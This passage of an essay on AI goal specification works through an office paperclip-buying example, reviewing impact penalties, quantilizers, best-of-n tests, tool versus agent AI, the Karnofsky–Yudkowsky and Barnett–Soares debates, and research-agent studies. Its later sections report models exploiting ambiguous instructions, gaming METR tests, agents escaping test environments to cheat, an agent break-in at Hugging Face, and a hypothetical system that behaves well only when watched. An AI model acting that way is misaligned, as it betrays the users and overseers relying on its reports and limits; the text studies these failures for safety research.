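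Turner and colleagues' version, attainable utility preservation, comes from *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). It uses a set of auxiliary goals, which the system isn't trying to achieve, and penalises actions that change how well it could achieve them. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the formula as

adjusted score = R(a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(nothing).

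R(a) is the ordinary score of action a, Qᵢ(a) is how well the system could do on auxiliary goal i after taking that action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. "Nothing" is a baseline action, usually doing nothing.

Suppose the auxiliary goals are a full cupboard next door and plenty of cash in the office's account. Having the clips by Friday is worth $60 to the office, and R is $60 minus the total cost.

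| Action | R | Cupboard next door | Cash | Penalty before λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B. Order online | 51 | 10 | 9 | 1/20 = 0.05 |
| D. Take the box | 58 | 2 | 10 | 8/20 = 0.40 |

Without the penalty, the system takes the box. When λ is between 20 and 1,020, it orders online. Above 1,020, it does nothing, and the office has no paperclips. Overman and Bayati point out that the original method has no principled way to choose λ. They adapted the penalty to language-model agents, using scores from overseers instead of auxiliary goals, and reported that the adapted penalty reduced harmful behaviour while largely preserving performance.

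The table also assumes that the system couldn't easily restock the cupboard. If it could buy a replacement box that afternoon, the cupboard's score after the theft might be 9 instead of 2. Theft and the online order would then have the same penalty, and the system would steal at every λ low enough for it to act at all. Relative reachability has the same problem, because the system can always put a stolen box back. Both methods are better suited to preventing large or hard-to-undo damage than small wrongs.

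Someone also has to choose auxiliary goals that the harm would affect. If the only one were cash, the method would penalise the purchase but not the theft. The method can penalise improvements too, since it counts increases in what the system could attain as well as decreases. For example, the system would lose points for negotiating a discount on all future stationery, because the discount would make more cash attainable.

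### Blocking one bad option at a time

The manager could instead forbid the system from taking boxes from next door. But like Bostrom's smile-making machine, the system may move on to its next-best method. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* notes that, of the methods the ban doesn't cover, this may be the one most similar to the forbidden method. For example, the system might take a box from the firm upstairs. If the manager then forbids taking things from other firms, it might empty a colleague's desk drawer, and if she forbids taking anything without paying, it might leave one cent as payment.

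Each of these rules is sensible and removes one bad option, but none changes the standard that made stealing attractive. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* warns that the strategy the system turns to instead may be just as dangerous as the blocked one.

Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat, designed fleets for a naval wargame. The game's rules required players to keep part of the fleet away from the battle as fuel tenders. One of Eurisko's heuristics led it to consider using warships for this. The idea proved useful and prompted a change to the game's rules.

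A broader rule such as "don't steal" covers all the manager's cases at once, but only if the system applies "steal" as she would. It also doesn't prevent harms unrelated to stealing. By the omitted-attribute theorem, a strong enough optimiser can still do great damage through anything that neither the standard nor the rules protect.

Individual rules help more when the search is weaker. Suppose two of the 1,000 ways to get paperclips are thefts, and they are the two cheapest. A maximiser steals every time, and if the manager forbids one theft, it commits the other. A quantilizer with q at 10 percent steals 2 percent of the time, and forbidding one theft roughly halves that. So an incomplete list of rules can still be useful, provided the system isn't searching for whatever the list leaves out.

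### Tests on language models

Researchers seem to have published few tests of these remedies on language models. The tests closest to a quantilizer use best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers the model has written. This makes no answer more than n times as likely as before, so best-of-10 has the same bound on harm as a quantilizer with q at 10 percent, while best-of-1,000 gives almost no protection.

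Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, tested a softer version of best-of-n. It picks an answer at random with probability proportional to e^(λ × score), where λ sets how much a higher score raises an answer's chance of being picked. When λ is zero, every answer is equally likely. When λ is very high, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n, which always takes the top answer.

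The experiment used 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. It used small reward models with 44 million parameters as proxies and an established reward model to represent true quality. In runs where best-of-n first improved quality and then reduced it, the softer method reached the peak without the later fall. In runs where the proxy was always at odds with true quality, the softer method's best setting was zero, which means ignoring the proxy's score.

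But Khalaf and colleagues needed a sample of answers with true quality scores to find the right setting. They suggest getting the scores from a stronger model or a more expensive reward model. An office with a reliable measure of what it wanted, even an expensive one, would already have solved much of its problem.

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) tested rules combined with search in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. They had a model with about 7 billion parameters write 256 answers to each of 714 prompts from collections designed to elicit harmful answers. A safety filter removed the answers it flagged as unsafe, and a reward model selected the highest-scoring answer from the rest. A separate classifier then checked whether that answer was safe.

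With one answer per prompt, 9.1 percent of the answers that passed the filter were unsafe. With 256 to choose from, 13.4 percent of the chosen answers were unsafe. For 1.6 of those 13.4 percentage points, only unsafe answers had passed the filter. In the rest, a safe answer had also passed, but an unsafe one scored higher. As with the manager's rules, the search favoured bad options that the filter had missed.

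The result depended heavily on the reward model. When Wachi and colleagues kept the same answers and filter but used a different reward model, the unsafe share fell to 6.8 percent at 256 answers. They also tried limiting how far the choice could move from the answers that passed the filter, measured by chi-squared divergence. This restrained the increase with the first reward model. With the second, it chose unsafe answers 8.7 percent of the time, more often than taking the top score did, because the second reward model tended to rank safe answers higher.

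Their guarantee for such methods is also looser than a quantilizer's. If 1 in 1,000 of the answers that pass the filter is unsafe, a method that moves as far from them as a 10 percent quantilizer does could choose an unsafe one up to about 9.6 percent of the time. The quantilizer would do so at most 1 percent of the time, because it caps the increase in probability for each answer separately. Under either guarantee, unsafe answers that pass the filter can still be chosen.

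## Asking for a plan instead of an action

The filters in those tests were programs, but the office could use a person instead. Its request for "the best way to obtain paperclips" is worded like a question, and a system that only answers questions won't spend money or take anyone's box. The manager would read the suggestion and decide what to do.

### Google Maps as a model

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for such systems in 2012, when he criticised the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) for assuming that advanced AI would have to act on its own. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces that part of his critique.

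Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by things like distance and likely traffic and shows the one that scores best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice. Both a tool and an agent, in his comparison, use the data they have to calculate which action scores highest on some measure. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it, along with its likely effects and other actions that scored well.

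Karnofsky thought programmers could separate calculation from action in almost all modern software, and probably in much more capable systems too. He argued that a tool would have no goal of its own and so no reason to mislead anyone, though it might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first. If it needed more data, it could report what it needed and why, or use a few simple methods that people had approved in advance.

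Other writers were already discussing "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions. They usually pictured an oracle as a confined agent, whereas Karnofsky's tool wasn't an agent.

Karnofsky had worked out much of this a year earlier in an exchange with the programmer Jaan Tallinn (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*). He sketched the tool as a short program that turns the user's request into a standard, predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores each outcome by that standard and reports the best action. He thought only the prediction step would need abilities beyond those of the people and computers of the time. For the first step, he assumed a function that infers what a speaker wants as well as a human does.

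That assumption solves much of the office's problem before the search begins, because such a function would fill the gaps in the request the way a good colleague does.

Tallinn brought up the "hidden complexity of wishes", the idea that a wish leaves out most of what the wisher cares about. Karnofsky agreed that this was a problem for a system designed to bring about an outcome, but he didn't think it was a problem for a system that only reports, because the user can look at the answer, add a constraint and ask again. If theft were at the top of the office's list, the manager would type "without stealing" and get a new list.

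Karnofsky told Tallinn that a very powerful tool would be enormously dangerous because it would help its user get whatever they wanted.

### Yudkowsky's reply

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) accepted that a system of this kind might be the best approach, but disputed that it avoided the hard problems.

He first argued that someone must still specify what makes a plan good, because displaying a plan instead of carrying it out doesn't change which plan ranks first. If the standard is lowest total cost and theft is among the options, theft ranks first either way. Karnofsky's sketch also has the system check every possible action, which no real system can do. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route. A planner has to take shortcuts, so its answer also depends on which plans those shortcuts find.

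Every plan has too many effects for anyone to read a full list, so the system also needs a standard for choosing which ones to report to the user. In the comments under his reply, Yudkowsky imagined two plans for rescuing his grandmother from a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A system that didn't know the music was valuable might describe both plans the same way. The report can therefore omit the same things that the standard for choosing the plan omitted, and the user would have no warning.

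He also argued that people can't check some plans even when they see them in full. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, its recommendation is based on a search through billions of possible continuations. If an AI system proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, a person can't confirm by reading it that the protein will fold as predicted. But a laboratory could test the protein before any patient took it, and Karnofsky's approach relied on this kind of trial and correction.

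Requiring the plan to be understandable, or the predictions to be accurate, gives the system something else to optimise. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, Viliam Bur, a man asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers that he will soon die of it, and he takes his own life in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. In a milder version, the system tells the office that there will be no paperclips by Friday, so nobody orders any and the prediction comes true.

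This can happen only if the system chooses its answer partly for its effect on the reader. In the comments, Karnofsky proposed displaying plans by a fixed procedure that doesn't aim at any effect. Yudkowsky doubted that a fixed procedure could make a superhuman plan understandable, since explaining something well usually involves predicting what the listener will misunderstand.

They also disagreed about what ordinary software shows. Karnofsky said developers had repeatedly built displays that let people understand and correct programs whose inner workings they couldn't follow. Yudkowsky cited the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, which blended 107 algorithms and would be much harder to question than a map. Karnofsky suspected its developers had good ways of seeing why it made each recommendation, but neither had checked.

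### When a manager can catch a bad plan

Karnofsky's approach works well in the office example. The system ranks five options by total cost and puts "take a box from next door without asking" at the top. The manager reads it and orders online instead. The description includes the objectionable part, so she can recognise it at once and reject it with almost no effort, even if the system has no information that theft is wrong.

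But suppose the top line reads "Collect a box from the fourth-floor cupboard. Free, ready today." If the manager assumes the cupboard belongs to her own firm, she will approve the theft, because nothing in the report prompts her to ask whose cupboard it is.

Sometimes the plan contains no clue that anything is wrong. An online shop might be cheap because it sells its customers' card details. The manager could discover this with some research, but she is unlikely to do any for a $7 order. If a plan had thousands of steps in a field she doesn't know, she might not be able to find such a problem.

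Review also gets weaker as more bad plans rank above the first good one. Suppose the manager spots a hidden problem nine times out of ten and reads down the list until she reaches a plan she accepts. If one bad plan ranks above the first good one, she accepts it 10 percent of the time. If 20 bad plans do, and she spots each problem independently, the probability that she accepts one of them is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. In practice, she would probably stop trusting the system after spotting a third plan that involved theft, which is an advantage a person has over an automatic filter.

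A manager who wants the neighbours' box won't reject a plan that gets it. The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists misuse as a concern about tool AIs, even if the AI itself is safe. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* concludes that systems that only answer questions are safer than ones that act, but still not particularly safe, because people can be manipulated or come to depend on the answers.

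### Plans that acquire resources

How much the office can rely on review depends partly on how often high-scoring plans are bad. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, an essay by Rob Bensinger, argues that plans for sufficiently hard goals are dangerous in themselves. Bensinger thinks the danger comes from the sequences of actions that would push the world into a very hard-to-reach state, not from something mysterious about agents or self-awareness. To leave aside who carries out the plan, he imagines picking one at random from all the plans anyone could write, knowing only that it would achieve some superhuman feat.

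The usual argument for this starts from the fact that money, computing power and influence help with almost any hard goal, so plans that acquire more of them are more likely to succeed. As in the omitted-attribute theorem, a plan can often gain these resources at the expense of things the goal doesn't mention. Only a small share of the plans that work will leave those things alone, unless the search also selects for that. A plan that harms them will do the same damage whether a person or a machine carries it out.

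Suppose a paperclip company asks for the best way to control the world's paperclip supply. Strong plans would probably involve buying up wire mills, driving rivals out of business and influencing regulators. Such a plan would be no better for the rivals even if the company's staff carried out every step themselves.

Most everyday questions need no such plan. An office that wants 1,000 paperclips can buy them from a shop. Owning a wire mill would cost much more and barely improve the chance of having the clips by Friday. Extra resources start to matter when someone demands near-certainty, but they don't help a system that only ranks the five options by price.

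The argument also has the same form whatever the goal is, and it clearly fails for some difficult goals. Chess programs beat grandmasters without acquiring money or influence, because their programmers gave them only chess moves to choose from. So the argument must apply only beyond some level of difficulty or some range of available actions, and nobody has established where that threshold is. Founding a very large company is a more plausible case for concern than proving a theorem, because both are hard but the company affects many more people.

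Another objection is that real systems don't pick plans at random. A language model trained on human writing will tend to suggest the kinds of plan that people write, which gives some of the protection that a quantilizer gets from ordinary behaviour. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* similarly pointed out that training favours simple networks, so it doesn't draw at random from all those that perform well, but wasn't sure how much this mattered to the argument. Human precedent seems a good guide for office supplies but is a worse one for superhuman feats, because nobody has ever planned one successfully.

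In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to picturing advanced AI as a single rational mind pursuing a goal. He thought general intelligence could instead take the form of many AI services. Bensinger's argument applies even without a single mind, but only if somebody asks for a complete plan for a very hard goal. People who use separate services for separate tasks may never ask for one, although whoever combines the results could still put together a harmful plan.

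### Vague questions to research agents

Deep research agents search the web and write long reports with citations. They are close to Karnofsky's tool because the user reads the report and decides what to do. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the user's question leaves things out.

They first collected questions that three junior researchers had asked an agent called DR Tulu over two weeks. When an answer was unsatisfactory, the researcher rewrote the question and tried again. This produced 203 pairs of first and final questions, and in 176 of them the final question contained new information. Of those 176 first questions, 45 percent lacked scope, such as a period or place, 37 percent lacked precise terminology, and 33 percent lacked preferences about the answer. Some lacked more than one of these. The junior researchers shared only the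 questions that had gone wrong the first time, so the figures don't show how common such gaps are in general.

These pairs also show Karnofsky's loop working, since a person saw a poor answer, added a constraint and asked again. But the participants had been told to check each answer carefully and were asking about their own research.

Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing benchmarks. They gave the original and altered questions to DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5.4 with search tools. Another model scored every answer by how well it met the needs expressed in the original question. The average scores on one benchmark, ResearchQA, were as follows.

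| Agent | Complete question | Without preferences | Without scope | Without precise terms | Without all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.791 | 0.694 | 0.615 | 0.565 | 0.294 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 0.610 | 0.496 | 0.466 | 0.449 | 0.215 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.840 | 0.763 | 0.681 | 0.624 | 0.334 |

Across all three benchmarks, removing everything lowered the average score by 26 to 65 percent. Some of this drop was unavoidable, because no agent can be sure of a detail the user left out. For instance, one question asked about using a nebulised drug to manage bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsillectomy, DR Tulu wrote mostly about patients coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

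When all three kinds of information were missing, citations supported the agent's claims about as well as before. The share of cited documents that supported the claims went from 50.5 to 50.9 percent for DR Tulu and from 70.9 to 68.8 percent for GPT-5.4. The starting figures weren't high, but neither change was statistically significant. A reader who checked the sources would therefore find nothing new to object to, and could detect the problem only by noticing that the report answered a somewhat different question.

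The agents rarely pointed this out. Most often they answered with no sign of having noticed a gap, which happened in 48 to 93 percent of runs when all three kinds of information were missing. GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13 to 18 percent of those runs, and the other two agents did so in at most 2 percent. The public version of DR Tulu doesn't support follow-up messages, so its failure to ask may partly reflect its design. But an agent can state an assumption without needing a reply from the user, and in most runs the agents didn't do that either.

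Stating an assumption didn't reliably help. In three of the four conditions, answers that stated an assumption lost more quality than answers that ignored the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents mainly noticed the more serious gaps. A stated assumption still gives the reader something to correct, and a score for the first answer doesn't measure that.

Removing preferences, the category closest to a missing standard for "best", did the least damage. It lowered scores significantly in four of the nine combinations of agent and benchmark, compared with seven each for scope and terminology. But there were fewer preference questions, only 27 in ResearchQA, which makes a real effect harder to detect. The category also includes layout and requests for comparisons, as well as criteria for judging. And a report can discuss price, speed and quality side by side, whereas an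 order for paperclips has to go to one shop. The result is good news for people who ask for reports, but it doesn't show that an agent can safely guess what "best" means when it has to choose.

### From answering to acting

Karnofsky thought that software normally advises people and leaves the acting to them. Yudkowsky replied that most of the software that people never see acts on its own. A computer reallocates its memory without asking permission, and factory robots move without first suggesting each movement to a worker. He argued that developers usually leave people out when the drawbacks of human advice outweigh its benefits.

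Tallinn had pointed out that someone could turn a tool into an agent just by writing a loop that asks the tool for the best next step, carries it out and asks again. Karnofsky agreed that this would probably be easy. He had also suggested dropping human checks on each type of data-collection request once that type proved reliable.

Language models have developed in much this way. GPT-5.4 by itself produces text, but in tests by Wen and colleagues, a harness let it search the web and open pages, with up to 15 tool calls before anyone saw a result. Tongyi DeepResearch could also run programs. If the harness included a shop's order form, the office's question about the best way to obtain paperclips could end in a purchase. Missing limits matter more when a model can act, and in AM-Bench, agents broke far more constraints when those constraints weren't clear. The manager could still review the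 plan if the harness made the agent wait for her approval.

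## Whether a system that understands a request will do what was meant

An approval step helps only when the manager notices that something is wrong with a plan. She would need it far less if the system understood what she meant and acted on it. Several critics of AI-risk arguments think any system clever enough to be dangerous would do both. They therefore find it contradictory to imagine a superintelligence that ruins the world by taking a request literally.

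### The argument from intelligence

The critics' argument has two premises:

1. A system able enough to be dangerous can work out what people mean.
2. A system that can work out what people mean will act on it.

If both premises are true, a dangerous system won't misread the paperclip request. The first premise is easy to accept. To seize the world's steel against human opposition, a system would have to predict what people will say and do. Such a system could also predict that an office manager who asks for paperclips doesn't want her filing cabinets melted down. Even language models that are too weak to seize anything already interpret the request correctly.

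The psychologist Steven Pinker gave a well-known version of the argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He held that interpreting a speaker's intentions in context is part of intelligence, so engineers couldn't build a superintelligent machine and forget to include it. This supports the first premise better than the second. Defining intelligence to include acting on what people mean wouldn't show that nobody will build a system with every other ability of a superintelligence, and such a system would still be dangerous, whatever we called it.

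Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, described an earlier exchange on the same point. Yudkowsky had imagined a superintelligence that measures happiness using a neural network that has learned to tell smiling faces from frowning ones. He thought it might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Bill Hibbard, whose proposal Yudkowsky was criticising, replied in 2006 that this machine would have to be intelligent enough to control a galaxy but unable to distinguish a smiley face from a human face.

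Loosemore agreed with Hibbard and tried to explain what is wrong with such stories. His paper's title refers to a machine that is told to maximise human pleasure and puts everyone on a dopamine drip. He thought these scenarios assume a logic-based design with explicitly written goals. They also assume a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which a system that has reached a conclusion can't consider that its reasoning may have failed. Loosemore argued that a superintelligence would know that its concepts are imprecise, that its probabilities may be wrong and that it has to cut its searches short. If its programmers protested that they never meant the drip, it would have strong evidence of an error. If it answered "I don't care", it would be acting as if it were infallible while knowing that it wasn't. Loosemore expected it to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to weigh many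 soft constraints at once, as he thought human minds do.

This is persuasive about mistakes of fact. If the office's system has concluded that the fourth-floor cupboard belongs to the office, and the manager tells it otherwise, it would be reasoning badly to keep believing its first conclusion. But suppose its goal is the lowest cost per clip. Her protest is then good evidence of what she wants but no evidence of what the clips cost. A LessWrong reply, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, makes this point about Yudkowsky's position. On Yudkowsky's view, the machine would understand the protests and update its beliefs about its programmers, but it would carry on anyway because nobody had programmed it to want what they wanted.

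Loosemore thought this answer merely repeated the incoherence he had pointed out. His complaint had some basis, because two writers he quoted had described a powerful genie that "recognizes only precise specifications of rules and values", which does sound like a failure to understand. Yudkowsky had also said that a system told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains instead of improving the code. Loosemore reasonably asked why a system that is supposed to consult its programmers before acting would rewire them before asking.

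The answer depends on how the developers build the check. Yudkowsky was picturing the programmers' satisfaction as a score, which the system can raise by rewiring the programmers. Loosemore was picturing consultation with the programmers as a limit on which actions the system may take, as "don't steal" was a limit on the office's options. Rewiring the programmers before consulting them would break that rule.

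Loosemore noted that nobody had built a human-level logic-based system, while about seven billion human-level systems of the other kind, people, already existed. Today's language models are neural networks, so his doubts about the logic-based design look well founded. But people also show that a mind can be flexible, sensitive to context and fully aware of what someone meant, and still do something else. Ullman's son, for example, understood what his father meant by "put the phone down" and kept watching.

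### The Outcome Pump

The reply that denies the second premise predates Pinker's and Loosemore's versions. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which uses a tiny time machine to reset time unless the outcome the user specified occurs. If the user specifies heads and tosses a coin, it comes up heads. The user can also give each outcome its own reset probability. If that probability is 99 percent for heads and 1 percent for tails, the final result of a fair toss is 99 times as likely to be tails as heads.

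In the story, the user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building with their mother trapped inside. The Pump doesn't accept English, so the user holds up a photograph of her and sets the Pump to make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body through the air, far from the centre. Pressing the Pump's regret button would make a reset almost certain, but a burning beam falls on the user before they can reach it.

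If the user tries again and rules out explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky argued that the user would never finish adding such patches, because they are trying to write down in advance how to judge every path events could take. The user wanted her alive, unburned and not terrified. They would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but would rather avoid it. He concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". A genie that shared all the user's criteria would be safe, and the user wouldn't need to make a wish.

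The story's setting makes the explosion more likely. Suppose the mother had one chance in 10,000 of an ordinary rescue and one in 1,000 of being thrown clear by an explosion. If the user asks only that she leave the building, the Pump raises both chances in the same proportion, and the explosion accounts for ten of every eleven cases in which she gets out. Rewarding her distance from the building makes an explosion even more likely. Now suppose the office uses the Pump to get 1,000 clips by Friday, when there was already a 90 percent chance that someone would buy them and one chance in 1,000 that they would arrive in some dreadful way. The dreadful way then accounts for only about one success in 900. An incomplete wish is most dangerous when the good ways of fulfilling it were already unlikely, or when it rewards increasingly extreme results. The quantilizer's bound on harm relies on something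 similar.

The Pump understands nothing, so the story doesn't dispute the first premise. The story is about how much a standard must contain before it is safe to give to something powerful. If an AI system uses knowledge of people to improve its predictions but its standard stays the same, it will get better at predicting the manager's horror without becoming any less likely to cause it.

### Knowing what was meant and aiming at it

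In 2013 Bensinger summed up this reply in the slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care". He was answering people who thought a superintelligence that misused a wish must be stupid, weak or malicious. He pointed out that it might instead understand the wish perfectly and have some other goal.

One online commenter objected that a superintelligence has to know that "make paperclips" means making them without killing anyone, so its programmers can simply tell it to make paperclips in the way they mean. Bensinger replied that the programmers have to give the system its goal early on, when it can't yet understand an instruction like that. They must therefore put "the way we mean" into criteria that the early system can use, and their mistakes go into those criteria. By the time the system understands people well enough to spot the mistakes, it is already pursuing the flawed goal and has no reason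 to replace it.

Soares, who worked at MIRI, drew a similar distinction in *The Value Learning Problem*. He wrote that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, and that this might fit human intentions poorly. Neither he nor Bensinger ruled out a machine that acts on what people mean. Bensinger wrote that programmers who found out how to make a system care about their true intentions would have solved the problem. So the second premise is true of only some possible systems.

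Two systems can have the same accurate model of the manager but different goals. One has the goal of doing whatever she means. The other has the fixed goal of the lowest cost per clip and uses the model only to predict what she will do.

| Situation | Goal is what the manager means | Goal is the lowest cost per clip |
|---|---|---|
| She will review the order and can block it | Proposes 1,000 clips | Proposes 1,000 clips, since she would block more |
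| She is away and nobody will check | Orders 1,000 clips | Orders 100,000 from the factory |
| She explains that 1,000 is plenty | Takes this as a reason to order 1,000 | Takes this as a forecast that she will block a larger order |
| Someone asks what she would have wanted | Answers accurately | Answers accurately, unless a false answer would lower the cost |

In the first row, the two systems behave the same way, which makes them hard to tell apart by testing. A better test would give each system information about her wishes that makes no difference to what anyone will do. Suppose she is away all week and each system learns from an old email that she dislikes plastic-coated clips. The first system switches to plain steel, while the second does so only if steel is cheaper. But if the second system suspected a test, it might switch too.

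One argument from the MIRI side for expecting a system to end up like the second one is that reality corrects false beliefs but not wrong goals. A system that understands human psychology poorly will make bad predictions about people, and probably about other things too, but a system that places no value on human welfare can be just as good at astronomy as one that does. Training for general ability therefore improves a system's understanding of what people mean without necessarily changing what it aims at.

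That argument is weaker for systems trained directly on human judgements. Raters give a low score to a chatbot that answers the literal question and ignores its obvious purpose, and training then makes such answers less likely. But training corrects only the behaviour that raters can see, and both systems in the table would pass whenever the manager was watching.

### The dispute over GPT-4

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, usually did what its users meant. Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that this should make Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger more hopeful.

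Readers often thought Barnett was saying that MIRI had expected AI systems not to understand human values, so he began by saying that this was not his claim. His argument depends on separating three achievements. A system might understand what people value but keep silent or lie about it. It might give people usable judgements about whether any given outcome was good. Or it might have the goal of bringing about good outcomes. Barnett said that MIRI had treated the second achievement, which it called "value identification", as a serious problem in its own right, and that GPT-4 had come close to solving it to the standard of an ordinary person, but he made no such claim about the third.

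Barnett cited as evidence a 2017 talk in which Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. The first difficulty he listed was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett didn't expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at a task like that. He also quoted Yudkowsky's statement that a description covering all the judgements a person would make would be finite but not small. Barnett thought that if a wish needed to contain those judgements, a model that reproduces them fairly well had supplied much of what was missing.

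Soares replied that the hard part was making an AI care about values, and that he had never thought it was getting the AI to understand them. He also disputed that GPT-4's answers solved even the middle problem. He said it is fairly easy to know what to do when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. In his view, a safe goal needs a concept of value that stays good when a powerful system optimises for it, and answering moral dilemmas as well as a person doesn't provide that.

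Yudkowsky said that the complexity of wishes mattered because all of it had to get into the system's preferences, and that his critics had missed how this differs from getting it into the system's predictions. In May 2024 he added a note to the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* saying that the essay's example isn't about an AI. He later wrote that even a perfect evaluator of outcomes might simplify only some approaches to alignment, because nobody knows how to direct an AI toward any chosen goal. Barnett answered that this did not affect his narrower claim.

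Bensinger conceded the most. Barnett quoted him as saying that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted that AI would reach the language abilities of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, before it could match people at science in general. As late as 2010, Yudkowsky had praised a comment saying that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence.

That concession affects Bensinger's argument about timing. He assumed that developers would have to set a system's goal before any system understood English well enough to help them. Instead, models came to understand English while they were still fairly harmless, so developers can now use a model's judgement of what people mean while training its successor. They don't have to write "the way we mean" as a formula, but they still have to make sure that training instils the goal they want, and Bensinger's distinction between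 knowing and caring still applies to that.

Both sides can find support in MIRI's writing. In a 2017 research agenda, MIRI warned that a system clever enough to work out its operators' goals might still not pursue them, which fits Soares's memory. In the same passage, MIRI called it implausible, "if not impossible", to write out those goals in machine-readable form even for simple tasks, and proposed that systems should learn them. So MIRI did describe specification as a problem separate from motivation, as Barnett said. It's harder to say how much of that problem GPT-4 removed, because MIRI expected learning to help and GPT-4 had learned.

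The more useful disagreement is about strong optimisation. A model might judge nearly every paperclip plan as well as a sensible person, but using its judgement as a goal could still be dangerous because a wide search would pick out its rare serious mistakes, just as it picked out the suppliers' misplaced decimal points. Soares argues that answers to everyday questions reveal little about how reliable a model's judgement would be under such a search. In Barnett's favour, buying paperclips doesn't require a wide search, and language models don't normally act by maximising an explicit evaluator's score.

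To test the disagreement, Barnett asked for a prediction of something people could do in specifying values that models wouldn't be able to do by, say, 2028. Soares proposed training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect the coming models to invent an indirect answer such as "whatever people would want if they thought it through". He admitted that this test was only loosely connected with the ability in question, so the result probably wouldn't settle the argument either way.

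### After 2023

A year later, Barnett agreed with a reader that his post was important but badly executed, and restated his main idea more simply. Around 2015, he wrote, many people in AI safety expected developers to give a general AI a specific goal, which it would follow rigidly to a disastrous extreme. A common example was an AI told in English to make as many paperclips as it could. Language models usually carry out such instructions in the way the user intends. Barnett's claim is about how the models behave, and it doesn't rest only on their ability to understand the instructions.

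In this form, his claim is that the systems developers have built mostly satisfy the second premise, not that all intelligent systems do. Bensinger's thought experiment can't refute that claim, but bad behaviour by real models could.

In their 2025 book for a general audience, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argued that developers train an AI system rather than design its goals, so it may acquire strange drives that happen to produce good behaviour in training but very different behaviour once it has more power. This argument doesn't depend on a literal-minded machine or a badly worded goal, because the system could have aims nobody chose however well the office words its request.

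*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares, suggests that a system with alien motives might still be reliable enough in practice, even in situations unlike its training. The essay is more optimistic than they are that this could work for systems smarter than people, but it calls relying on it extremely dangerous and agrees that having to try is an alarming prospect. It treats the question as a matter of how reliable the system is. An agent that bought 1,000 clips correctly on each of 10,000 occasions might be reliable enough for an office, whatever its motives, but not reliable enough to run a country's power grid.

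### Models that know better

Some tests of language models now distinguish understanding a request from complying with it. Choi and colleagues reported in 2025 that models can identify an ambiguity in a user's instruction and exploit it as a loophole. They gave the models an ambiguous instruction and a goal that conflicted with what the user wanted. The stronger models sometimes chose the reading that served their goal, and their reasoning mentioned both the ambiguity and the conflict. Bridgers and her colleagues found similar behavior in children. However, the experimenters supplied the models' goal, so the study doesn't show whether a model would have a conflicting goal in ordinary office work.

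METR reported in June 2025 that recent models sometimes gamed its tests on ordinary tasks, and that when asked, they said the user wouldn't want this. Nobody had told these models to work against the user. Their answers are evidence that they understood the task, although a model that recognises a problem when asked about it may not have considered it while working.

Gaming has become common enough to complicate the measurement of ability. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model completes it half the time. In June 2026, it found that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored the model's cheating, and was higher when cheated tasks counted as successes than when they counted as failures. Neither choice is clearly right, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly.

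The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents, across all the major AI companies, in which agents clearly went against the intentions of developers or users. Anthropic has described agents that broke out of their test environments to cheat on tasks. Lists of incidents don't show how often this happens, because they leave out the far more numerous cases in which an agent did as it was asked.

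### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most thoroughly studied case took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on a set of computer-security tasks called ExploitGym. Some of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI and two independent research organisations published reports on the incident on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

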